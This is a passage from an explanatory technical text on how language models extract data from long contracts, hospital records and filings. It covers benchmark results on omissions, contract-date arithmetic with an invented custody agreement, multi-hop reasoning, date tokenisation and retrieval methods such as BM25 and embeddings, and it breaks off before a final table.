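If omissions are independent, missing one fund doesn't change the chance that the model will miss another. Real omissions often come in groups, because a model that overlooks a page or ends the list early misses many entries at once. Suppose the model returns all 50 funds 96 per cent of the time and only the first 25 the other 4 per cent. It still misses 2 per cent of the funds on average, but 96 per cent of its lists are complete, compared with 36 per cent if the omissions were independent.

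A company therefore can't tell from average recall how many of its lists are complete. Someone who knows roughly how long a list should be will probably notice if half of it is missing, but finding one missing fund among 50 means checking the whole schedule.

### The amount a model has to write

Both of the benchmarks called ExtractBench test how well models produce long lists. Ferguson and colleagues, at the company Contextual AI, published theirs in February 2026. Its 35 documents contain 12,867 values, which human annotators extracted by hand. The averages for each type of document, with results for all six models combined, are:

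| Document type | Pages | Fields in schema | List entries | Tokens in correct output | Valid outputs | Fields correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 3 | 12 | 20 | 3,416 | 90% | 12.5% |
| Credit agreements | 137 | 13 | 16 | 883 | 67% | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 42 | 16 | 310 | 25,366 | 39% | 20.8% |
| CVs | 3 | 31 | 44 | 3,222 | 62% | 18.4% |
| Company financial reports | 60 | 369 | 182 | 24,418 | 0% | 0% |

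The credit agreements had the best results, although they were by far the longest documents. The two Claude models scored zero on them because Anthropic's software rejected every agreement for exceeding its 100-page limit, which lowered the overall result. The four GPT and Gemini models produced valid output every time and got 81 to 87 per cent of the fields right.

On research papers, the same four models got between 0 and 48 per cent right. These papers were less than a third as long and had almost the same number of fields, but some fields were lists of 100 or more citations, so the correct output was almost 30 times as long. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that output length matters more than input length.

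Output length can't explain everything, though. Research papers required slightly more output than the company reports, yet 39 per cent of the attempts on them were valid, compared with none for the reports. The number of different fields probably matters too, since a paper's citation list repeats one simple pattern while the company reports require 369 fields. With only five schemas, the benchmark can't measure the two effects separately.

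The score of zero on company reports may also understate how well the models found values. Of the 42 attempts, 19 returned nothing and 20 failed because of a comma after the last entry, which strict software rejects. A simple program can remove these trailing commas, and those 20 outputs may have contained many correct values.

The sports results had the opposite problem, with mostly valid output but few correct fields. The scoring treats a whole list as one field, so a model that arranged the athletes' records incorrectly could fail the entire list even when most of the individual values were right.

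Ferguson and colleagues repeated the test with the providers' structured output modes. Valid outputs fell from 51 to 37 per cent overall, partly because all three providers rejected the schema for CVs as too complex. But GPT-5.2's score on research papers rose from 6.2 to 51.0 per cent, and GPT-5's from 0 to 32.3 per cent. Enforcing the schema therefore helped these two models with long lists.

### Precision and recall in long documents

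Zhang and colleagues, at the extraction software company LlamaIndex, published the other ExtractBench in July 2026. It has 370 documents, of which 252 are short (up to 10 pages), 98 are medium length and 20 are long (more than 50 pages). The researchers compared 14 systems, including models prompted directly, specialised extraction services and coding agents, which are models that can open files, write and run programs, and revise their output.

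The following results are a selection, with scores in per cent and costs in US cents per page:

| System | F1, short documents | F1, long documents | Precision, long | Recall, long | Cost, all documents | Cost, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9 | 27.9 | 83.7 | 26.5 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77.4 | 35.8 | 71.2 | 33.7 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 95.7 | 78.9 | 94.0 | 78.6 | 27.8 | 4.3 |
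| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 90.1 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 87.5 | 16.2 | 3.4 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 94.2 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 34.4 | 50.6 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 8.1 | 7.5 |

On long documents, most of what Gemini 3.5 Flash returned was correct, but it returned only about a quarter of what the schema specified. The gap between its precision and recall comes from missing list entries, because under the benchmark's rules a missing list entry lowers only recall, while a wrong or missing value in an ordinary field lowers both measures.

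Documents for which a system returned nothing explain little of the gap. Such a document scores zero on both measures, and Gemini's precision averaged 83.7 per cent over 20 documents, so it can have returned nothing for at most three. The models also left out entries despite an instruction in the prompt to include every row of a list.

The difference was greatest for tables of more than 1,000 rows. Every model prompted directly scored below 10 per cent on these, while Claude Code scored 87.8 per cent. The longest table, a list of unclaimed property, had 26,725 rows. At 20 tokens a row, writing it out would take more than 500,000 tokens.

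Coding agents can write a program to extract rows instead of writing each one themselves, as the researchers' instructions suggested for large, regular tables. A short program can copy thousands of rows as easily as ten, but it can also copy many errors if the text it reads is faulty. Codex, working from a poor scan of a bankruptcy document with 250 parties, returned the first party as "ALTONORTHPOINT,LP", without the spaces, and garbled its email addresses. A search for the party's proper name would not find it, even though the party is on the list.

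Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures on long documents to systems that can't get through them in a single pass and stop early. Many of their long documents also require long lists, so their results don't show whether systems struggle with reading the document or writing the list. The results on credit agreements in the Contextual AI study suggest that writing the list is the bigger problem.

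LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, which came first overall, is made by the testers' own company. It leads Reducto on long documents by only 2.4 points, and that group has just 20 documents, so failing completely on one would lower a system's score by about 5 points. Three of the 20 are deliberately degraded copies of other documents.

The researchers emphasise that their product is more accurate than the coding agents at no more than half the cost, but that cost comparison covers all documents. On long documents, the product was still more accurate but cost about twice as much per page as either agent.

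Another reason for caution is that the answer key for real documents relies partly on values that several extraction systems agreed on, which could favour systems that make the same mistakes. The artificially generated lists avoid this problem because the researchers chose the values before creating the documents.

The direct-prompting results by length come from GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three GPT models the researchers tried, and Gemini with little reasoning, both chosen here as inexpensive setups. GPT-5.5 scored 88.7 per cent over all 370 documents when prompted directly and 93.6 per cent in Codex, but the researchers don't break down its direct-prompting score by length. The drop to 27.9 per cent came from an inexpensive model given a single prompt, so it doesn't show how the best models would do.

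### Clauses that models wrongly report as absent

The most complete way to miss a clause is to answer that the contract doesn't contain it. In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often models do this on 102 of the CUAD contracts. They gave 19 models the full text of each contract and asked about all 41 clause categories. The models had to return the relevant sentences or reply "no related clause", which was the right answer to about 70 per cent of the questions.

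The table shows how often four of the models gave that reply when the contract did contain a clause. Precision and recall are approximate, worked out from the published F1 scores and from F2, a similar measure that gives more weight to recall:

| Model | Wrong "no related clause" replies | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 71% | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B (compressed) | 30.6% | 35% | 73% |
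| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 31% | 13% |

Gemma 3 4B never wrongly replied that a clause was absent, which Liu and colleagues call impressive for a small model. But its precision was only 13 per cent, so it mostly avoided this error by returning text whether or not the contract had a relevant clause. The compressed version of Qwen3 8B had the highest precision of the four models but missed almost a third of the clauses entirely.

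An answer counted towards recall in this test only if it contained every word the lawyers had marked. GPT-4.1 did not meet this standard for about 31 per cent of the clauses. It reported only 7 per cent of the clauses as absent, and its answers for the other 24 per cent left out at least part of the marked passage.

Liu and colleagues describe the false "no related clause" replies as a sign of "laziness" or low confidence, but their test can't distinguish either from a failure to recognise the clause. Turning on reasoning mode reduced the uncompressed Qwen3 8B's rate of false replies from 24.8 to 11.0 per cent of the clauses. Compressing the model to save memory raised the rate from 24.8 to as much as 30.6 per cent.

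Uncommon clauses were the hardest to find. GPT-4.1 mini's F1 score was about 0.9 on parties and governing law but near zero on some rarer categories, including uncapped liability and the notice period for stopping a renewal. All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date.

### Omissions from hospital records

Hospitals use language models to summarise patient records, which can contain hundreds of notes. Omissions are harder to define in a summary than in a list of parties, because a summary is meant to leave things out, but a doctor who relies on the summary faces a similar risk. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool built into electronic health records, at a group of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises their findings.

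The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 hospital visits and used an average of 5.8 per cent of the available notes. Yesil Science describes this as ignoring more than 94 per cent of the record. That is true of the notes, but the tool may have missed a smaller share of the facts, because hospital notes often repeat one another. Measuring omissions would require a list of the facts that each summary should have included.

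The researchers also built an automated detector, which divided the summaries into short statements and compared them with the record. In 671 summaries, it marked 11.79 per cent of 40,452 statements as hallucinations. The detector makes mistakes, although Yesil Science calls all the marked statements fabricated. In a check on five summaries, it disagreed with doctors on about nine of 295 statements, or 3 per cent. If it made mistakes at the same rate elsewhere, the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 9 per cent, if all the mistakes were false alarms, to about 15 per cent, if they were all missed hallucinations.

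When the tool summarised the same record twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9 per cent of 385 pairs. Running the tool again might therefore reveal some omissions, but a doctor would still have to check the notes to see which version was right.

Older tools had to select which notes to use because their models could take little text. One at UC San Diego Health used the original GPT-4, with a combined limit of 8,192 tokens for input and output, according to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. Current models can take far more, so if a tool still uses only a small share of the notes, that is probably because its developers designed it that way.

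Giving a model all the notes doesn't prevent omissions. *MedAgentBrief* describes a Stanford test of a tool, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, that summarises a hospital stay from every signed physician note. Of the summaries that doctors reviewed, 25 per cent had missing information, 20 per cent had factual mistakes and 2 per cent had made-up content, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

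Many of the missing items were never in the notes the model received. Some concerned events after the tool had written its overnight draft, and others were laboratory and pathology results stored elsewhere in the record. The rest included details the model received but did not prioritize. Better access to the record could fix the first two problems, while the last requires more precise instructions about what a complete summary must contain.

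## Why adding a term to an effective date goes wrong

Even a model that misses nothing in a contract may have to calculate a value that the contract does not state. The invented custody agreement never gives the end of its extended term, so a model has to work it out from three passages. In the JPMorgan study of real custody agreements, the unaided gpt-3.5-turbo hardly ever did this kind of calculation correctly.

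### Six steps to an end date

The calculation has six steps, counting the final report:

| Step | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the term | Clause 2 | Three years |
| Find the anchor date, from which the term runs | Clause 1 | 1 April 2019 |
| Apply the amendment | Amendment No. 1 | Eighteen more months |
| Apply the counting convention | Not stated | 1 April 2019 is the first day |
| Do the arithmetic | | 31 March 2022, then 30 September 2023 |
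| Report the result | The schema | 30 September 2023 as the end date |

Clause 2 sets the term at three years from the effective date but doesn't specify whether that date counts as the first day. If 1 April 2019 counts as the first day, the third year ends on 31 March 2022 and the extra eighteen months end on 30 September 2023. If the count starts on 2 April, both dates fall a day later.

Legal systems differ on whether a period includes its first day. In UK statutes, a period "beginning with" a date includes that date, so a three-month period ends the day before the same date three months later. Japan's Civil Code normally leaves out the first day, unless the period starts at midnight. A model trained on many contracts and laws has both conventions in its training data.

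The end date also determines the deadline for stopping a renewal. Clause 3 requires at least 60 days' notice, so the last day to give it is 1 August 2023. That leaves 60 full days, from 2 August to 30 September.

In a real contract, the anchor date may be far from the clause that depends on it. *LegalCore*, a dataset of contracts that average about 25,000 tokens, contains references to the same event that are very far apart.

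The date itself may also be ambiguous. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, ask what date is 10,000 days before 5/4/2025 and accept both 18 November and 17 December 1997, because 5/4 could mean 5 April or 4 May. If the custody agreement gave its effective date as 01/04/2019, a model that read this as 4 January would put the end of the extended term at 3 July 2023.

### Plausible wrong answers

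Each of these answers comes from a single slip, with every other step done correctly:

| Slip | End of extended term | Last day for notice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 September 2023 | 1 August 2023 |
| Counting from the signature date | 11 September 2023 | 13 July 2023 |
| Missing the amendment | 31 March 2022 | 30 January 2022 |
| Counting the eighteen months from the amendment's date | 13 August 2023 | 14 June 2023 |
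| Replacing the three years with eighteen months | 30 September 2020 | 1 August 2020 |
| Leaving 1 April 2019 out of the count | 1 October 2023 | 2 August 2023 |
| Treating years as 365 days and months as 30 | 21 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |

A model that counts from the amendment's date and also leaves out the first day gets 14 August 2023.

Only the 2020 date is obviously impossible, because an amendment signed in February 2022 can't have extended the term to 2020. The other answers are all believable, and 31 March 2022 was correct until the parties signed the amendment.

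The smallest error could be the most expensive, because a company that gave notice on 2 August would give only 59 days and the agreement would renew. The other errors put the deadline too early, so a company that acted on them would still give enough notice. However, a company that missed the amendment might find in mid-2022 that the supposed deadline had passed, and give up on stopping a renewal that was still more than a year away.

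### Month ends and leap years

Months have different lengths, so adding months to a date can give a day that doesn't exist. In the custody agreement, eighteen months after 31 March 2022 would be 31 September 2023. Moving back to the last real day of the month gives the correct date, 30 September, but carrying the extra day forward gives 1 October.

Moving back to a real day doesn't always give the right date. Suppose the parties extended the agreement by another six months. Adding six months to 30 September 2023 gives 30 March 2024, but the six months that start on 1 October end on 31 March. It is safer to add the months to the first day of the new period and then subtract a day.

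Adding months one at a time can also give a different date from adding them all at once. Adding one month to 31 January 2023 gives 28 February, and adding another gives 28 March, but adding two months at once gives 31 March. A contract with several short extensions can therefore end on a different day from one with a single extension of the same total length, unless the parties specify how to count.

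Leap years cause similar errors. A three-year term whose first day is 1 March 2021 ends on 29 February 2024, but a model may return 28 February, which would be the correct end date in a non-leap year. A term that starts on 29 February 2024 has no matching date in 2025, so its first anniversary could be 28 February or 1 March. The last day to give 60 days' notice before 31 March is 30 January in most years but 31 January in a leap year.

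Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Employing Label Models on ChatGPT Answers Improves Legal Text Entailment Performance*, describe how an early ChatGPT handled such a case. ChatGPT was asked whether a one-month period agreed on 30 January of a non-leap year expires on 28 February. Under Japan's Civil Code, it does, because a period ends on the last day of its final month if that month has no matching day. ChatGPT worked out 28 February correctly but answered "No" because the articles it had did not mention a time of day or holidays.

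### How errors combine

Small error rates add up over several steps. Suppose a model gets each of the first five steps right 95 per cent of the time, and errors in the steps are independent. The chance of working out the correct date is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

If the model also reports its result correctly 95 per cent of the time, the chance of a correct final answer falls to about 74 per cent. To get 95 per cent of final answers right, it would have to get each of the six steps right about 99.1 per cent of the time.

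Errors are seldom independent in practice, because a badly drafted contract can make several steps difficult at once. The model would get 95 per cent of contracts right if the errors in all five steps fell on the same 5 per cent, but only 75 per cent right if no contract had more than one error. Assuming independence gives a result close to the bottom of this range, so the assumption is fairly pessimistic.

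Errors can also carry over from one step to the next. One test in *Time as Structure* gave a model a starting date and a chain of two or three later dates, each a fixed period after the one before. It then changed the starting date, and the model had to correct the rest. The small model Gemma 4 E4B got 97 per cent of the first dates in the chains right, 96 per cent of the second and 93 per cent of the third.

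About 93 per cent of the three-date chains were entirely correct, more than the 87 per cent that multiplying these rates gives. The third date depends on the first two, so its accuracy already reflects most of their errors, and multiplying the rates counts those errors again.

Two errors can cancel out. Suppose a model wrongly puts the end of the custody agreement at 1 October 2023, then wrongly requires 60 full days between the notice and that date, excluding both. It arrives at 1 August, the correct deadline. *Time as Structure* reports a real case in which one model reached a correct tribunal deadline through two errors.

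A second model works best as a check if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each is wrong on 5 per cent of contracts and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25 per cent. But if an ambiguous clause leads both to the same anchor date, their agreement is little evidence that the date is right. In *Time as Structure*, for example, two extraction systems chose the same wrong anchor.

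### Answering directly or writing out the steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to calculate each token, so a model that answers with the date alone must do most of the calculation before it writes anything. In "30 September 2023", the day comes first, and whether it should be 30 or 1 depends on the counting convention. If a schema has only a field for the end date, the model has nowhere to write out intermediate steps unless it reasons before filling in the schema.

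When a model writes out the steps, each result becomes part of its context. Once it has written that the initial term ends on 31 March 2022, it only has to add the extension to that date. Reasoning models write such steps before they answer, often in text that the user doesn't see.

Researchers study the difference with multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine two or more facts. For example, "In which city was the founder of Northmere Bank born?" is a two-hop question because a model has to identify the founder before it can find the birthplace.

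#### Two-hop questions

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews the early experiments. In 2023 Press and colleagues described a "compositionality gap", where a model can answer two simple questions separately but not the question that combines them. In 2024 Biran and colleagues looked inside models for the cause and found that even when a model had correctly identified the linking fact, such as the founder's name, its later layers often failed to use it.

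Those experiments concerned facts that models had learned in training. In extraction, both facts are in the text, which might make the task easier. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with models trained from scratch. Each problem had seven short sentences. Three each gave one person's birth year, three each said that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and one was the question. To answer, a model had to find whose birth year the person shared and then look up that year.

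Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and no model with up to 8 billion parameters reliably did better, even after training on a trillion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 per cent, but most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Other wordings and answer formats didn't help. These models are far smaller than the leading ones and had only general training, so the result shows how slowly the skill develops rather than what current products can do.

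In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested whether the usual training method teaches this skill. They created artificial facts and asked two-hop questions whose linking fact had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard transformer, trained to predict every token, answered almost none of them correctly.

The researchers then designed models that run the text through the same layers twice and pass the linking fact to the second run as a token. When trained to predict only the answers, two of the three versions were almost perfect. When trained on every token, as language models normally are, their accuracy rose and then declined. The models could still recall both facts but became worse at the second step.

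*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) also reports success with explicit intermediate results. Its method, which trains a model's intermediate states directly, did about as well as written reasoning on two-hop questions. It beat other methods that don't use written reasoning by more than 20 per cent on one version of the task and 7 per cent on another.

Longer chains remain hard even for much larger models. On GraphWalks, Claude Mythos 5 was much better at finding direct links than at following links over several steps.

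#### Direct answers and written reasoning in 2026

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of answering on questions about legal dates, drawn from Chinese laws and court cases. In separate tasks, a model has to calculate the number of days between two events in a case, decide whether a legal right has expired, and decide whether the time limit for suing has passed.

The table gives each model's score for direct answers, followed by its score with reasoning turned on. The first two tasks use accuracy in per cent, and the third uses F1:

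| Model | Days between events | Expired rights | Time limits for suing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.2 → 98.0 | 59.4 → 69.4 | 60.5 → 70.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.8 → 98.6 | 77.2 → 74.4 | 83.0 → 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 → 98.2 | 62.8 → 64.4 | 67.7 → 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7 → 77.6 | 62.2 → 57.2 | 77.1 → 69.4 |

Reasoning nearly eliminated counting errors for Gemini and DeepSeek, and more than doubled the small Qwen model's score. GPT-5.4 already scored 98 per cent without reasoning. The models chose from a fixed list of answers, which is easier than producing a date, but the difference between direct and reasoned answers is still large.

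On the two tasks with legal time limits, reasoning helped GPT-5.4 but lowered most of the other scores. These tasks have only 180 and 109 cases, so small differences mean little. Qwen lost some of its score on expired rights because 41 of its 180 responses reached the output limit before giving an answer. It got 74.1 per cent of the others right. A company that turns on reasoning therefore has to set the output limit high enough to leave room for the answer.

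Li and colleagues also tried prompts that set out the legal steps to follow. These shortened Qwen's output by 70 per cent on expired rights and 35 per cent on time limits for suing, and the researchers say the model did as well as it did with open-ended reasoning. A prompt for the custody agreement could likewise ask for the term, the anchor date and any amendments before asking for the end date.

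The model has to write out its working before it answers, because an explanation written afterwards can't change the answer. Nguyen and Nguyen asked ChatGPT whether statements followed from articles of Japanese law. It got 67.0 per cent right when it gave only an answer, 67.9 per cent when it answered and then explained, and 70.6 per cent when it reasoned first. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, however. When the researchers repeated the reason-first prompt ten times at the same temperature, the best and worst runs were between 4.6 and 12.8 points apart.

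Correct working doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. One of their questions concerned a one-month period agreed on 12 July. ChatGPT correctly calculated that it ended on 12 August, but the question proposed 13 August, so ChatGPT added a day, reasoning that 13 August was not a holiday, and accepted the wrong date. Newer models can make similar mistakes. In *Time as Structure*, GPT-5.4 sometimes worked out that a tribunal claim was late and then reported it as in time.

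### How models represent dates

Before a model can calculate with a date, it has to recognise the day, month and year. A tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, may split a date in the wrong places. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao give the example of 10271606, meaning 27 October 1606. GPT-4o and Llama 3 split it into 102, 716 and 06, so the first token mixes the month with the day and the second mixes the day with the year. Qwen's tokeniser splits it into single digits.

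To measure this, the researchers compare a model's tokens with a correct division into day, month and year:

F = 0.10 × split + 0.10 × separator + 0.05 × (N − N₀) + 0.30 × θ

F is the date fragmentation ratio, and higher values mean worse fragmentation. "Split" is 1 if the tokeniser breaks up the day, month or year, and 0 otherwise. "Separator" is 1 if it loses the marks between them. N is the number of tokens, N₀ is the number in the correct division, and θ measures how much the two sets of tokens differ.

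Models were generally less accurate on dates with higher ratios. GPT-4o mini, for example, answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly when dates had the form DD/MM/YYYY and 61.2 per cent when they had no slashes. It also did better on dates from 2010 to 2025 than on those before 2000 or after 2025. But many of the questions required knowledge of historical events, such as which team a footballer played for on a certain date. Models may therefore be less accurate on unusual dates because they have learned less about those periods, and not only because of how the tokeniser splits the dates.

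A model's layers can put the pieces of a date back together. The researchers tested how many layers four small Qwen models needed to recognise that two differently written dates were the same. For dates up to 2010, the 7-billion-parameter model needed only 14 per cent of its layers and the 0.5-billion-parameter model needed half, and the researchers conclude that larger models reassemble dates sooner. But for dates from 2010 to 2025, which are the most relevant to current contracts, the three largest models all needed between 57 and 61 per cent, and the smallest never reached the required accuracy.

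Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) extended this work to English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They translated 750 questions and wrote the dates in four ways for each language, producing 15,000 questions. The models had to answer without demonstrations of step-by-step reasoning, because writing out the steps might have hidden the tokeniser's effect.

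The researchers calculated the correlation, r, between a revised fragmentation ratio and accuracy in date arithmetic. An r of −1 would mean that accuracy falls in a straight line as fragmentation rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlation was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. Fragmentation therefore accounts for about 94 per cent (r²) of the variation in accuracy in Hausa and 3 per cent in English.

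In English, a better predictor of accuracy was how well a simple linear formula could recover dates from a model's internal state. Across three kinds of question about time, this measure's correlation with accuracy was 0.77 in English but only 0.10 in Hausa. One explanation is that a model can add years more easily if it represents them as points along a line.

These correlations don't prove that changing the tokeniser or the internal representation would improve accuracy. Oddly, GPT-4o scored 71.3 per cent in Arabic but 54.3 per cent in English, and the language model that judged the answers agreed with the majority of human reviewers only 87 per cent of the time. Still, the weak correlation in English suggests that split dates are not the main reason for errors with English contracts.

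### Putting events in order

To apply several amendments, a model has to put them in chronological order. The order isn't always obvious, because a contract may refer to an earlier amendment without giving its date.

*LEXTIME* (Barale, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill with 512 questions about pairs of events in US federal complaints. In one example, a company appeals against a ruling and later reaches a settlement, and the question is whether the settlement followed the appeal. Half the correct answers were yes and half were no, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo had the best overall score, 77.6 per cent.

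GPT-4 Turbo did best, at 80.8 per cent, when the complaint stated one event and only implied the other. Legal texts often make it clear what must have happened between two dated events. Paraphrased events and events in subordinate clauses were especially common among the errors. Both occur in contracts, where one clause may call an event "termination" and another "the end of the term". Asking the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy in most cases, although GPT-4 Turbo's best overall score came from such a prompt.

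Newer models are much better at ordering events with clear dates. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 correctly ordered four events from a case 98 per cent of the time, with or without reasoning. Those events all had exact dates at least a day apart.

Accuracy falls when some of the dates are relative, such as "three years after the founding". Sun, Tong and colleagues, in *Temporal Reasoning Breaks under Mixed Time Expressions in Large Language Models*, a paper from March 2026, took biographies with exact dates and replaced some of the dates with other expressions. The models then had to put the shuffled events in order, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Their error rates were:

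| Model | 4 events, exact dates | 4 events, mixed | 10 events, exact dates | 10 events, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 21% | 41% | 68% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 44% | 69% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 56% | 94% | 98% |

The replacements may have made some questions unfair. GPT-4 helped create them, and many are vague rather than relative, such as "the mid-1990s" for 1995. The paper's example replaces 1953 with about seven years after the founding of the People's Republic of China, which would be 1956. Contract terms are usually more exact. "Three years from the effective date" gives a definite date if the model finds the effective date.

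### The step that fails most often

Current models appear to be weakest at choosing which date to count from or which rule to apply. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash counted the days between events correctly about 98 per cent of the time, but scored only 64 to 74 on questions about legal time limits. Those questions also required the models to remember Chinese law. A contract usually states its own periods, so the gap should be smaller for contracts.

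*Time as Structure* also found that errors on contracts usually came from choosing the wrong starting event and almost never from the arithmetic. This evidence is limited because a single assessor judged the results, and only 19 of the links between dates that the two systems found in 41 contracts were complete enough to calculate with.

Applying a very large number of amendments may be nearly as difficult, since even GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often lost track of long series of changes. The counting convention is mainly a problem for smaller models. When calculating tribunal deadlines, GPT-5.4 subtracted the extra day every time, while the three smaller models hardly ever did.

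## Giving the model less text: retrieval and search within the document

A custody agreement may run to dozens of pages, but a few short passages determine when it ends. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches the document for such passages and gives the language model only what it finds, which can avoid some of the errors that come with long inputs. But if the search misses a passage, the model can't use it.

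### How retrieval works

The software splits the document into passages, or chunks, and indexes them. For each question, it ranks the passages and gives the model the highest-ranked ones, often three to twenty.

A common way to rank passages by their words is a formula called BM25. A passage earns points for each word it shares with the query. For a passage of average length, with typical settings, a shared word adds

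ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)] × 2.2f / (f + 1.2)

N is the number of passages, n is the number that contain the word, and f is how often the word occurs in this passage. Suppose a contract has 100 passages, of which 60 contain "date" and two contain "non-renewal". One occurrence of "date" adds about 0.5 points to a passage's score, and one of "non-renewal" adds about 3.7, because rare words are better clues to what a passage covers. Repeating a word adds little, so a passage with "date" ten times gets only about 1 point for it.

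BM25 can't match "expiry" with "end of the term", because the two have no words in common. Embeddings can. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, that a separate model produces from a text. Training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The software compares the query's list, q, with each passage's list, p:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results, and the bottom line adjusts for the size of the numbers. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, out of a maximum of 1.

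### Searching the custody agreement for its end date

Suppose the software splits the invented custody agreement into six passages and searches for "expiration date". The similarity scores here are invented too:

| Passage | Words shared with the query | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Opening lines | None | 0.35 |
| Clause 1 (effective date) | "date" | 0.55 |
| Clause 2 (term) | "date" | 0.72 |
| Clause 3 (renewal) | None | 0.68 |
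| Schedule A | None | 0.15 |
| Amendment No. 1 | None | 0.60 |

If the software passes two passages to the model, BM25 selects clauses 1 and 2. The model would then calculate 31 March 2022, which was the end date before the amendment. The amendment scores zero unless the software treats "dated" as a form of "date".

An embedding search selects clauses 2 and 3 instead. The model then has the three-year term but neither the effective date nor the extension, so it should return null. If the search returned four passages, they would include everything the model needs.

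A developer can improve the search by adding queries for the effective date and for amendments. This is easier in extraction than in a chatbot, because the schema lists every question in advance.

### How missed passages limit accuracy

If a fact appears in only one passage and the model can't guess it, the model can be right only when the search finds that passage:

accuracy = recall of the search × accuracy with the right passage

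A search with 80 per cent recall and a model that is right 95 per cent of the time give an accuracy of 76 per cent. Even a perfect model would reach only 80 per cent. The limit is lower for values that depend on several passages. The end of the custody agreement's extended term depends on three passages, so if the search finds each one 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it finds all three only 73 per cent of the time.

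In *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, Kobeissi and Langlais (2026) measured how often searches miss the right page. They used 150 questions about company filings and retrieved five chunks of text for each. A search by embeddings found the right filing for 88 per cent of the questions but only 34 per cent of the pages with the evidence. A search that first ranked whole pages, using a model they had trained on such filings, found 55 per cent of those pages.

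The small model Qwen2.5-7B then answered the 50 questions that required a figure from the accounts. It got 12 per cent right with the best standard search, 30 per cent with the trained page ranking, and 34 per cent when the search covered only the right pages. Limiting the search to the right pages nearly tripled its accuracy, but it still failed on two-thirds of the questions.

#### Words or meanings

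BM25 found only 7 per cent of the pages in that study. It did far better in *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026), which tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 51 questions about the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat. The model answered 51.0 per cent correctly with BM25 and 15.7 per cent with embeddings. Giving the model 16 passages instead of eight raised the score for embeddings to 35.3 per cent.

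The documents and questions probably explain the difference. The Gujarat accounts are mostly tables, with thousands of similar figures that are hard to tell apart by meaning. Many of the questions named a particular row and column. Kobeissi and Langlais think BM25 failed in their test because the questions and the filings used different words for the same things.

Embeddings seem to work better than keyword search for retrieving text from contracts. In *All for law and law for all*, Keisha, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that embeddings beat BM25 on a collection of contracts and privacy policies. Passing more chunks to the model raised recall, but a smaller share of the text was relevant.

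Merging the two methods' rankings doesn't always help. In both financial studies, the merged ranking did better than one method alone and worse than the other. It found 23 per cent of the pages in the company filings and gave 29.4 per cent accuracy on the Gujarat accounts.

#### Passages that lose their context

Splitting a document can also separate a value from the words that explain it. Amounts in the Gujarat accounts are in lakh (100,000 rupees) or crore (10 million), and the unit is typically in a header 13 lines above the figure. When Tamang and colleagues split the text into chunks of 800 characters, 67 per cent of the chunks with figures had no unit. Without the unit, a model could get the amount wrong by a factor of 100.

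The researchers then had the software copy the nearest headers into each chunk. When chunks were 2,000 characters long, almost all of them included a unit, but 29 per cent still had no financial year.

### The Addleshaw Goddard test

In October 2024 the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reported on a tool it was building to review contracts in company takeovers. For the tests, Raini, Kennedy and colleagues split public contracts from CUAD into overlapping chunks of 3,500 characters (*The RAG Report*).

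They customised the search for each type of clause. They embedded a typical example of the clause rather than a question, since one exclusivity clause resembles another more than it resembles a question about exclusivity. They combined this with a weighted list of keywords. In a search for change-of-control clauses, for example, "change" within five words of "control" counted five times as much as an ordinary match.

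In contracts of 20 chunks or more, the customised search put 95 per cent of the labelled clauses in the top ten chunks, compared with 73 per cent for a plain question. Recall rose from 27 to 91 per cent for exclusivity clauses and from 90 to 99 per cent for effective dates.

The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo extract nine types of clause from contracts of 40 to 60 chunks. After the first answer, a second prompt accused the model of missing something. A neutral request to check the answer had made no noticeable difference. The average F1 scores were:

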